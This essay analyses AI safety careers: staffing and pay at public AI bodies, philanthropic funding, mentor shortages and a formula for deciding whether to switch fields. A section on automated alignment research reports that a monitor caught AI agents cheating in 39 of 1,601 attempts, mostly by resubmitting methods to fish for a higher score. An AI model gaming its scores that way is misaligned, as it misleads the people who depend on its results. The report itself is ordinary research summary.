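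Some posts with "AI" in the title would waste her training or exclude her. The AI Office's legal officers need a law degree and at least two years' relevant experience. Its operations specialists coordinate correspondence, meetings and procurement, which many other people could do as well as she could. In July 2026, Britain's Cabinet Office offered up to £163,000 for an AI innovation director to promote the use of AI across government departments (Dunton, 2026, *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director*). She should also turn down hardware verification unless she wants to change fields, because knowing how a model represents a concept would not help her protect a secret key inside a chip.

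### Staff, pay and eligibility

Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the AI Office has 145 staff, including 38 in the safety unit and 34 in regulation and compliance. Counts of the safety unit in mid-2026 range from 36 to just over 40. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, compares the Office's pay and recruitment with the British institute's. The table combines these figures with those for CAISI.

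| Body | Staff | Funding | Advertised pay | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 145, with 38 in AI safety (July 2026) | €46.5 million (2025 report) | $55,000–120,000, lightly taxed (2025) | EU citizens |
| UK AI Security Institute | About 250, with about 90 technical (August 2025) | £100 million at its launch | £85,000–95,000 for the research post described earlier | Nearly all nationalities, for many technical posts |
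| US CAISI | Less than a third of the British institute's | $10 million a year, plus about $5 million from a loan in 2026 | – | – |

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts two of the main research institutes, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and CSET, at 40 and 20 FTEs respectively. Neither figure separates technical staff from lawyers and political scientists.

The lowest salary METR advertised, $286,000, is 2.4 times the top of the AI Office's range, though the low tax on EU salaries narrows the gap. The AI Security Institute has more freedom over pay than most of the British civil service. Its parent department, DSIT, offered an AI analyst in London £39,850 to £43,020 in May 2026 (*AI Adoption & Preparedness Analyst*, 2026), about half what the Institute offered its researcher.

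Hiring in Brussels is also slow. In 2025 recruitment took several months, and some applicants accepted other jobs in the meantime. The Commission's 2026 call, which closed on 8 September, was for places in a database from which officials pick the best matches when a vacancy arises. To be hired, a candidate must pass a standard EU test, know two EU languages and comply with conflict-of-interest rules, so anyone who holds shares in an AI company should ask about those rules early. The first contract lasts a year, and the Commission can extend it to six years. The 40 posts also depend on the 2027 budget.

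These obstacles partly help a researcher who qualifies. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, told Transformer that the pool of AI experts with European nationality is very small. The runner-up for a post is therefore likely to be much weaker than in an open competition, so she would add more by taking the job. She would also probably not duplicate her colleagues' skills. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that, when a member of the European Parliament asked about the Office's expertise, the Commission replied that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds and singled out cybersecurity.

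### A few technical people in government, or many in research

When the Centre for Future Generations published *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* in 2024, the Office had not yet appointed a head of safety or a lead scientific adviser. The European think tank argued that such bodies depend on a small number of outstanding scientists. It contrasted the Office with its British counterpart, which in under three months had hired people with more than 50 years' combined experience at leading AI companies. The American counterpart had hired Paul Christiano, who had led work on model alignment at OpenAI.

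The case for such hires is that an official can influence many companies at once. If an official notices that models can recognise a required test and gets the requirement changed, the change applies to every company that sells an advanced model in the EU. A researcher who publishes the same finding has to hope that each company reads it and acts. There are also few enough companies for a small team to oversee. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research organisation, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement and that they should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models.

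The w/N formula used earlier to compare fields gives little reason to move people from interpretability to government. Comparing McAleese's figure of 122 interpretability researchers with the safety unit's 38 people gives a threshold of 3.2, meaning that interpretability would have to be 3.2 times as important as government work to deserve the next person. But that compares a whole field with a single office. Adding the AI Security Institute's 90 technical staff raises the public total to 128 and lowers the threshold to 0.95.

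Britain offers the best evidence that technical officials can influence developers. The AI Security Institute has no regulatory powers, but Transformer found that the developers' own reports on GPT-5.6 and on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the Institute and none found by CAISI. The Institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who used to work at OpenAI, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. This supports putting technical people in government, but it is weaker evidence that a few are enough, because the Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

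Those who doubt that talent is enough can point to CAISI. Christiano is its head of AI safety, and Transformer describes its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. But they played only a peripheral part in 2026 when the administration put export controls on Mythos and Fable, and when it delayed and then approved GPT-5.6. CAISI tested the Anthropic model shortly before it went offline, but the president's advisers and cabinet secretaries fought out the decision among themselves. No company or agency is legally required to listen to CAISI.

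The administration also controls who runs CAISI and what it publishes. In April the White House forced out the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a *Washington Post* report that officials had realised Burns used to work for Anthropic. His successor left after about three months, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story based on two anonymous former officials, reports that by November the government had asked the centre to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials there might alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others thought the connection might bring it more prominence and money.

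This record is good evidence that able people can't make up for a lack of authority, but weaker evidence that they achieved nothing, because companies choose what to put in their reports and CAISI can no longer publish its own. Burns's dismissal is a more direct warning to interpretability researchers. Anthropic employs about a third of the people McAleese counts in the field, and their experience there makes them useful to a testing body but could count against them in a Washington hostile to the company.

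The AI Office has the authority that CAISI lacks, but its weaknesses are institutional. Its safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian report that draws on Politico, says the job then went to Matthieu Delescluse, a career official with a doctorate in neuroscience and no direct experience of AI safety. But he has spent years in EU administration, experience that the people MATS interviewed said technical candidates lack. A unit of technical specialists may do better under a head who knows how to get a decision through the Commission.

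The AI Office's small staff is a more serious problem. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the safety unit's present staff. It adds that even fewer independent evaluators are qualified to assess the leading models, so the Office can't easily hire outside help.

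Even a well-staffed office could settle only some governance questions. Reuel and colleagues warn against technical fixes for problems that are mainly political, such as which countries have a say in international rules. They add that some of the tools are open to abuse. For example, a chip that lets a government check for secret training runs might also let it spy on the hardware's legitimate users.

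Several researchers have made the move. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for Britain's AI Security Institute. Jan Brauner, a researcher at Oxford and the policy institute RAND, became the first member of the AI Office's safety unit. Simon Möller joined the Office from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz came from the British institute. At least two of the Office's staff moved to the British institute in 2025. These examples show that the move is possible, but journalists mostly name people who reached prominent posts. Nobody has followed those who left after a year, or estimated what research any of them gave up. People in policy also get little feedback on whether their work helped. A grantmaker quoted in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* said even advocates have little idea which of their actions helped.

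Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told a House hearing in July 2026 that government struggles to recruit people who can test models because they can earn more elsewhere. He proposed "tours of duty", in which experts serve for a limited time. This limits what a researcher loses if the politics turn against her, but also how much she can learn. If she works at half her normal productivity for the first six months, she averages 75% of it over a one-year contract, 88% over two years and 96% over six. A one-year tour makes sense for someone who will evaluate models from the first week. It is probably too short for standards or legislative work, where she might leave just as she was learning whom to contact.

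## Whether money, researchers or mentors are the limit

An interpretability researcher who wants to change fields needs an employer with money for her salary and, at least at first, a colleague with time to supervise her. People in AI safety disagree about which is scarcer, partly because they use phrases such as "talent-constrained" loosely. A more precise test is whether an organisation would prefer one more good hire or the cost of that hire in cash.

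Suppose a researcher costs an evaluation group $400,000 a year, including overheads, and the group can choose between the researcher and the same amount in cash. If it prefers the cash, it is funding-constrained. It may already have a candidate it can't afford, or need computing power more than people. If it prefers the researcher, it is talent-constrained, because it doubts it could hire someone as good for $400,000. A group that would give up $2 million for the researcher is much shorter of people than one that would give up at most $410,000.

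Several things can limit the same group at once. Suppose a group has 100 researchers, and its output rises by half a percent whenever either its staff or its computing budget rises by one percent. Adding one researcher then raises output by 0.5%. If the computing budget is $20 million, an extra $400,000 increases it by 2% and raises output by 1%, so the money helps more than the researcher. If the budget is $80 million, the same sum raises output by only 0.25%, so the researcher helps more. Both additions raise output in either case, but a single large grant can change which one is more useful.

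A field can look balanced on average while groups within it are stuck, for example if one has good candidates but no money and another has $5 million but nobody to lead a project.

Pay complicates the test too, since the EU AI Office might be less short of people if it could pay what METR does. An organisation's answer also reflects only its own needs. If it hires a researcher from another safety group, the field gains only the difference in value between her work in the new job and in the old one.

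### Too few people to supervise juniors

The closest thing to a field-wide test is a pair of interview studies from MATS, which matches junior researchers with experienced mentors. The earlier one, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (May 2024), by yams, Jones and colleagues, draws on 31 anonymous interviews with senior researchers, organisation leaders, funders and others. It divides staff into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly, usually on an existing agenda, and the study's examples include Neel Nanda and Chris Olah. Connectors link theory with experiment and create new agendas. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful managing people and projects.

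| Employer (2024) | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 FTEs | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10–30 FTEs | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The smallest organisations were generally short of money. They usually had one connector, the founder, and little use for another. By the time they reached about 20 people, they badly needed managers. So an organisation that doubled in size could go from being limited by money to being limited by a shortage of managers rather than researchers.

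These rankings are now out of date. For the late-2025 update from MATS Research, cited earlier on governance hiring, John Teichman interviewed 23 people and concluded that technical organisations mainly lacked senior staff to supervise others. Even at a well-funded organisation, each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops. Organisations therefore hire people who need little supervision, and they rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues who have worked with the candidate. Some larger organisations, however, had people free to supervise but could not hire because of internal limits on headcount.

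Teichman describes the update as a synthesis of impressions, so it doesn't show how many of the 23 interviewees held each view. MATS chose them and has an interest in concluding that the field should invest in training. In reply to a reader, Teichman said MATS had not formally checked how well the 2024 findings had held up. Still, a training programme has little reason to invent a shortage of mentors, since such a shortage limits its own growth.

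A shortage of supervisors is hard to end quickly because the field has to train most of them itself. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 senior researchers each supervise three juniors for two years. If a third of the juniors can then supervise others, the field has 200 supervisors. If only a tenth can, it has 130, which is growth of about 14% a year. Money can bring in a few supervisors from ordinary AI research, but they too need time to learn the field.

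The supply of juniors is growing fast. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. McAleese counts 604 technical FTEs, and growth of 21% a year would add about 127 posts. Even if the field were twice that size and grew twice as fast, there would be about 500 new posts, or one for every four or five fellows. Departures would open more posts, and some fellows attend more than one programme, but neither is likely to close the gap.

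MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work in AI safety, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. Either McAleese's count missed many alumni who have jobs, or MATS places its fellows better than most programmes do. The synthesis treats 80% as a rough upper limit for the rate across all fellowships.

Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, but people who apply to several have a better chance of getting a place somewhere. If every programme accepted 3%, 2,250 places would mean 75,000 applications. But if each person applied to five programmes, there would be only 15,000 applicants, and about 15% of them would get a place. Selection is also unreliable, because reviewers have little time for each application and even the best ways of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately well. Many programmes still accept fewer people than they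 have room for. The low rates show that selectors set a high bar, but they are poor evidence that everyone below it would have been useless.

Our probe researcher is in a better position than these applicants. Teichman's interviewees complained that a three-month fellowship is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who works well under close supervision. Two years of her own projects are better evidence that she can work independently, and she may already be able to supervise a newcomer's first probe experiment. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes research managers as particularly hard to find and points out that a good one need not be a great researcher.

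### How much money there is

Philanthropic money for AI safety has grown faster than the number of researchers. The largest donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people). Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

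The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) compares the main donors:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff (FTEs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | 2 |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |

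The total is about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, including the smaller funders on the list. Coefficient Giving's share falls from nearly three quarters to a little over half. Many of the figures are guesses based on public information. Longview's figure for 2026, for example, is twice what it reported by June. Some money also appears twice when one funder gives through another.

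The bulletin's $400 million for Coefficient Giving comes from public grants in two of its funds, while the organisation's own $351 million covers technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. The public database is also incomplete. Manifund (2026), a platform for small grants, found that it omitted Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

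Commitments also differ from spending. Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy models, is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, $68 million over three. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that the organisation is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 for all causes, and about half of that is for global health charities (The Next Web, 2026). If AI safety took the other $1 billion, nothing would remain for farm animal welfare or for biosecurity, which had already received more than $150 million. The AI figure therefore probably includes money that grantees will spend in later years.

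Even so, the sums are large compared with the number of researchers. The midpoint of METR's advertised salary range is about $395,000. If overheads and computing double that, one researcher costs $790,000 a year, and $1 billion would pay for all 604 of McAleese's technical FTEs for two years. Most of those researchers don't depend on Coefficient Giving, and much of its money goes to other things. But technical AI safety as a whole probably doesn't lack money for salaries.

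More money may be coming. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe has estimated that share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give nearly $40 billion to all causes. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026) estimates that philanthropists had given AI safety under $5 billion in total by mid-2026, and suggests the field could receive that much every year. But the money depends on stock market listings and on the choices of many individuals. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that his organisation has "basically no idea" what to expect.

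Extra money doesn't always buy extra work. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries to compete for the best people. Raising the salaries of 200 experienced researchers from $300,000 to $400,000 would cost $20 million a year, but it would increase the number of researchers only if it attracted people from other AI work or kept some who would have left. AI companies compete for the same people, so part of any increase in funding will go on outbidding them.

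### Why money doesn't move freely

Venture capitalists fund start-ups such as Goodfire because they expect to profit from selling interpretability tools. If Goodfire had never existed, they would probably have put the money into other start-ups, not into METR or a governance institute. Employing the 29 people McAleese counts at Goodfire therefore took no funding from evaluations or policy, though some of them might otherwise have worked in those fields. Any argument that interpretability takes too much of the field's money should exclude money that only interpretability could have attracted.

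The same applies to company payrolls and public budgets. A head of safety at Anthropic can move a post from interpretability to evaluations within the company but can't give the salary to the AI Security Institute. Philanthropic money is more flexible, but not entirely so. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Coefficient Giving's position prevents it from funding some broad groups of projects. Some grantees also don't want to rely on a single donor. New money from Anthropic's shareholders would reduce that reliance, but a group that tests Anthropic's models might find it awkward to accept.

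Small grants are a separate problem. The Long-Term Future Fund gives individuals and new projects $5,000 to $200,000 each, but it gives out only about $3 million a year and is in a transitional period. EA Funds (2026), which is launching a new fund for AI projects, argues that organisations need small grants to get started before they can use large ones. A researcher who needs $80,000 to study probes independently for a year may be unable to get it even while billions go to established groups.

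### Too few grantmakers, and perhaps too few generalists

Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide work as AI safety grantmakers. If they direct the bulletin's $1.8 billion in 2026, each is responsible for an average of $30 million to $60 million.

*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruitment post by a team leader at Coefficient Giving, gives nearly direct evidence of what the limit is. He writes that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that if he hires one fewer, the money usually sits in an account for another year. When a strong candidate declines an offer, the position often stays empty. Hiring rounds routinely ended with fewer hires than planned, and this one drew so few applications that he extended the deadline. Almost all of a good candidate's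 contribution would therefore be work that otherwise wouldn't get done.

The blogger Scott Alexander was sceptical, replying that he could name five organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that could each make good use of another $10 million. He also pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two to direct millions to groups like these. He saw no reason why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same if that works.

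The team leader gave several reasons why a good group might still lack money. It might want other donors, whose money is scarcer than Coefficient Giving's. It might be waiting for someone to review its application, or have found a new use for money soon after its last grant. Or its extra work might be worth doing but less valuable than other uses of the money. He added that new staff would spend much of their time working out what was missing and finding founders to build it, which takes far longer than answering applications.

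Alexander's objection refutes the claim that money is plentiful everywhere. When a funder has too few grantmakers, a group waiting in its queue is short of money, so the funder and the group would give different but truthful answers to the constraint test.

Coefficient Giving now uses its staff's time better. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. In one case, 12 days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. The average grant from its main AI fund also grew, from $1.7 million in 2025 to $3.2 million in 2026, based on Manifund's figures. Larger grants to familiar groups save grantmakers' time, but they leave newcomers waiting, and the funded groups must find supervisors for everyone they hire.

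Mentoring also limits how many junior people the funders can hire. The team leader has hired several people straight from university who did well, but said he could take only a limited number before he needed more experienced managers.

Some people in the field go further and argue that its greatest shortage is of generalists, such as programme managers, operations staff and founders. Ryan Kidd of MATS told the podcast Into AI Safety that amplifiers are the "low hanging fruit" of fieldbuilding. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes generalist openings that attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom satisfy the employer. It argues that a good head of operations can let an organisation hire several more researchers, while a vacancy at that level can stop it from growing.

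The evidence for this is mostly anecdotes, plus five unpublished interviews with operations professionals. The writer, who entered AI safety through a fieldbuilding fellowship, acknowledges relying on a few people who publish a lot. One commenter was astounded by the claim that almost nobody outside AI safety has built a field, since the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, has been organising people for 130 years. In 2024, yams and colleagues also thought that amplifiers were plentiful in the general population and that organisations often hired ones with little background in AI safety. Employers may therefore be short of generalists who already belong to their community, a shortage they could partly fix by hiring from outside it.

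A growing organisation may still need generalists most. A group of 20 researchers without a manager would probably pay more for a manager than for a 21st researcher. That is evidence about organisations of a certain size, and weaker evidence that generalists are scarcest everywhere. An interpretability researcher who likes managing people should seriously consider management, since she already has the technical background that outside managers lack.

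### What AI agents change

Some teams at the leading AI companies told Teichman that the way they work had completely changed in three years, and teams are moving towards agents that build whole software features unaided. Senior engineers get far more out of these tools than juniors because they notice and correct badly designed code, while juniors often accept it and build something that someone else must rewrite. The organisations he interviewed expect that within two to five years they will need fewer juniors for technical work and more people with good judgement about what to work on. Most of the technical organisations expect connectors to become more valuable within two years. Few organisations wanted more connectors in 2024, so someone who trained for that year's market would already have to adjust.

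Evidence from experiments is more mixed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 could do a common kind of safety research. They chose ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and obeying jailbreaks, and had the agents fix each one in a small open model. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours and could see one another's results. Each agent consulted a survey of the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again.

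Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closed on three to five benchmarks. They combined these shares using the geometric mean, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one benchmark. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score 53% on an ordinary average but zero here. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's performance on mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

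The agents improved the models on all ten failures. Models trained with the leading methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, models trained with the methods chosen for further testing did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison.

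For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who averaged two and a half years in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. The researchers spent up to eight hours on a proposal and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $128, excluding the cost of the chips, and one researcher working for eight hours would cost $1,200.

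The comparison favours the agents in several ways. The researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, whereas the agents made about 150 scored attempts on each failure and reported the best. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical random error of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high by luck alone. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the researchers were not necessarily the field's strongest. For these reasons, they don't treat the result as a direct contest.

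Anthropic, where part of the team works, also illustrates the result with a chart that is unflattering to the human researchers. For deception, it shows the agents closing 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%. The 20% is the average of six human proposals, while the 85% is the average of the agents' best method from each of several runs. According to the accompanying text, the best method was only 20% ahead of the best human proposal, which must therefore have closed well over half the gap.

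In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues gave each of 30 new runs one of the researchers' ideas as a starting point, and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so human guidance at the start added no measurable benefit, at least on problems where the agent can immediately check an idea against a score.

But the agents depended on earlier human research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published technique, and when Chen and colleagues removed the literature review, the agents closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%, though the researchers ran each version only once. Some of the earlier research was in interpretability. Against jailbreaks, the agents combined further training with edits to a direction in the model's activations that controls refusal, which Nanda and others had identified in 2024. On sycophancy,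 they used steering to generate cleaner training examples.

People also decided what counted as a failure and built or chose the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues suggest that humans do this, agents search for methods, and humans refine the best ones. Agents can't work on a failure that nobody has learned to measure, and the study offers little evidence about research whose results people struggle to judge. Somebody must also check the agents for cheating, which a monitor found in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these were agents resubmitting the same method to try for a higher score by chance.

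In an early trial closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on the alignment audit Sonnet 5 was optimising for, against 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. If results like this hold up, companies will need fewer people to try variations on known fixes and more who can find new failures and turn them into trustworthy tests. That is closer to the work of evaluators and of interpretability researchers looking for things nobody expected.

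### The limit in each kind of work

The evidence suggests that interpretability is limited by a shortage of experienced researchers who can supervise. Developers, investors and philanthropists all pay for the work, much of it needs little computing power, and junior applicants are plentiful. The evidence is only moderate because Teichman didn't separate interpretability teams from other technical teams. Independent researchers and small university groups are the most likely exceptions, and a modest grant may help many of them more than a mentor would.

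Evaluation groups are probably also short of experienced people, though the people they lack are often engineers. METR pays high salaries and still can't run evaluations as fast as regulators would need, which is fairly good evidence of a shortage at the largest groups. Smaller groups may lack access to models or money from donors other than Coefficient Giving, and a new hire would solve neither problem.

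The evidence is thinnest for scalable oversight. Irving's $160 million suggests money is available to people with a strong reputation, so the field may have too few people who can lead a research programme. Computing power could be an equally important limit inside companies, where most large training runs take place. Demand for junior staff may fall sooner in oversight than elsewhere. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presents earlier work on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which agents also outperformed human researchers, as a way to speed up oversight research.

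In technical governance, public bodies are short of money and limited in how they can hire. This is the best-supported conclusion for any kind of work, because CAISI's budget and the AI Office's nationality rule and pay scale are on record. It doesn't apply to think tanks and other private governance groups. Philanthropists can help governments only indirectly. Berger told Smith that government AI institutes have struggled to keep staff, and that the experts his organisation pays for now are the kind of people regulators could hire later.

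## Making the decision as a researcher, a team lead or a funder

The probe researcher with an offer from the AI Security Institute can combine her estimates in one formula, where A is her present job and B the new one:

gain per year = (1 − r/H) × q × vB × (1 − dB) − vA × (1 − dA)

The part before the minus sign is what the new work gains if she moves, and the part after it is what the old work loses. The inputs below are invented, and the unit is one year of her present work.

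| Input | Meaning | Evaluations | Technical governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | Horizon: the years over which she counts results | 3 | 3 |
| r | Working time lost to retraining, in years | 0.5 | 1 |
| q | Transferability: the share of her usefulness that survives the move | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| vB | Yearly value of the new work, done by someone who suits it as well as she suits her present work | 2 | 3 |
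| dB | Displacement in the new job: the share the runner-up would have contributed anyway | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| vA | Yearly value of her present work | 1 | 1 |
| dA | Displacement in the old job: the share her replacement will make up | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Gain | | 0.53 | 0.14 |

In the evaluations case, retraining takes half a year of her three, which leaves 83% of her time. Multiplying 0.83 by 0.7, 2 and 0.8 gives 0.93. Her replacement makes up 60% of her old work, so only 0.4 is lost when she leaves, and the net gain is 0.53. Governance work is worth more here and has fewer qualified applicants, but she loses a whole year and keeps only 30% of her usefulness. The new work is worth 0.54, so the net gain is 0.14.

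If her employer can't refill her post, and colleagues pick up only 10% of her work, the gain from moving to evaluations falls to 0.03. If the post is refilled but evaluations are worth no more than interpretability (vB = 1), the gain is 0.07. It is still positive, even though she would be worse at the new job, because someone else would do most of the old one. If the post can't be refilled and vB = 1, moving produces a net loss of 0.43 a year. The gain from moving to governance disappears if she takes a two-year contract and counts only those two years.

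### Which inputs decide the answer

The next table starts from the evaluations case and changes one input at a time across a plausible range.

| Input | Range | Gain at the lower value | Gain at the higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| vB | 0.5 to 4 | −0.17 | 1.47 |
| dB | 0 to 0.8 | 0.77 | −0.17 |
| dA | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| q | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| H | 1 to 6 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| r | 0.1 to 1 | 0.68 | 0.35 |

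The relative value of the two kinds of work matters most, followed by the two displacement figures and transferability. Retraining time, which people considering a move often worry about, matters least unless the time horizon is short.

People also disagree most about vB. The w/N model, with McAleese's headcounts and equal weights, gives a vB of about 1.2 and a gain of 0.17. Richard Ngo would put vB near zero. The researcher can narrow her own range by listing the last five things each team finished, famous or not, and finding out who used each one and what they did differently as a result. It helps to have two people with opposing views do this separately. If one arrives at 0.8 and the other at 3, the gain lies between −0.03 and 1.0, so her decision depends on which of them is right.

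She can estimate dA by asking her current lead whether he would refill the post, how long that would take and who might apply. If the post depends on a grant in her name, dA may be zero. Her own ability also affects dA. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the best junior interpretability researchers are far better than the decent ones, though he said he had no trial data to support this. A standout researcher should therefore expect her replacement to make up less of her work than an average researcher's would.

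The usual mistake with dB is to assume it is close to 1. In its early years, 80,000 Hours taught that a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations has not really saved 100 lives, since another surgeon would probably have taken the job, but it later gave this argument less weight. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) points out that when a candidate turns down a skilled job, often nobody suitable takes it. The person an employer prefers may also be much better than the next. But 80,000 Hours concedes that it is very hard to know what would otherwise have happened, so anyone who uses a single figure for dB is overconfident.

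The formula also ignores what the other people do next. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* points out that taking a job frees the next-best candidate for another job, where she may be the best candidate. In the evaluations example, if the runner-up contributes the same 0.23 a year in another safety post that would have stayed empty, the gain rises to 0.77. But if the researcher's replacement leaves an equally useful safety job, his 0.6 has only moved, and the gain drops to 0.17. Since new fellows outnumber new posts, a junior researcher's replacement will often be a newcomer who would otherwise have had no safety job, while a senior researcher's will usually come from another group.

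### The researcher

A researcher considering a move should first try a short project in the new field, because reading alone won't give her a good estimate of q. Four weeks is a reasonable length. Some of the organisations MATS Research interviewed wanted hiring trials of that length because they could assess four or five times as many candidates as with the usual three-month projects, though each candidate would produce less research.

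The project should be mostly work she hasn't done before. Training another probe on evaluation transcripts would only confirm that she can train probes. She could instead give an open model a set of tools, run it on 20 public tasks, and work out which failures came from the model and which from a broken set-up. An experienced evaluator could then check her conclusions and estimate how long the same work would have taken him. If she took four weeks and he would have needed two, she is starting at half his speed. But q describes the level she eventually reaches, so she should also look at whether the fourth week went much better than the first.

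She should write down her estimates before the project begins, because people who have enjoyed a month somewhere find reasons to stay. Joseph Bloom, who leads a research team at the AI Security Institute, writes in *Joseph Bloom's Shortform* that recording beliefs in advance and keeping observations separate from conclusions are a large part of how his team works.

A trial in the new field can also get her a reference from someone there, which employers trust more than an ordinary academic one. Employers complained to MATS Research that every professor praises every student. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that people who apply for a doctorate outside their original discipline are at a disadvantage. The disadvantage is roughly three quarters smaller for those with a recommender who publishes in the new discipline, but this is only suggestive evidence that the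 letter helps, since these applicants may also be better prepared.

The same study found that applicants who changed discipline and got in were less likely to graduate, and no more likely to produce exceptional work. *Become a better you* (2021) is more encouraging. It compares scientists' early and late papers and finds that the more a scientist changed direction, the more the impact of their work rose. This comparison leaves out anyone whose change of direction ended their publishing career. Scientists whose early work did badly also had more reason to change and more room to improve. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* finds that the most productive scientists switch topics less than others in the first 12 years of their careers, and more than others after that. One possible reason is that young scientists often switch because they find their topic boring or too hard.

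None of these studies covers AI safety, and moving from probes to evaluations is a much smaller change than moving between disciplines. Still, they give the researcher no reason to expect that changing direction will by itself improve her work. They are also a reason for her to ask whether she wants to do evaluations or only wants to get away from a probe project that isn't working.

She should also ask the employer who else would get the job. *Replaceability concerns and possible responses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says hiring managers in that community understand the question and may think better of a candidate for asking it. But a manager who has just made her an offer wants her to accept and will tend to say she is hard to replace. It is safer to ask factual questions, such as how many finalists could do the job, what happened the last time a candidate declined, and whether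 the post has ever been empty for more than three months. If two other finalists could start next month, dB might be 0.7, and the evaluations move in the example would lose 0.05 a year.

Fit could reasonably outweigh a small calculated gain. Nanda thinks people in AI safety give too much weight to how neglected a field is and overestimate how easily researchers can move between fields. He believes he would be much less effective elsewhere, partly because he needs quick feedback from his experiments. But he also thinks that interpretability attracts too many people, because it is fun and has better teaching materials, and that someone with no strong preference should probably choose a more neglected field. A researcher with no strong preference has a high q in the formula, so the decision depends on value and displacement. Someone who loves reading activations and dreads debugging other people's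 software may have a q of 0.3, at which the example gives no gain.

The formula also leaves out what she would learn. A post that teaches her to build realistic tests would give her a second skill, and she could return to interpretability later if she kept up with its methods. The type of post also affects her chances of being hired. MATS Research found that AI companies separate researchers, who try out new safety ideas, from engineers, who build them into products, and mostly fill the engineering posts with their own staff. An outsider who wants to join a company will usually do better applying for a research post.

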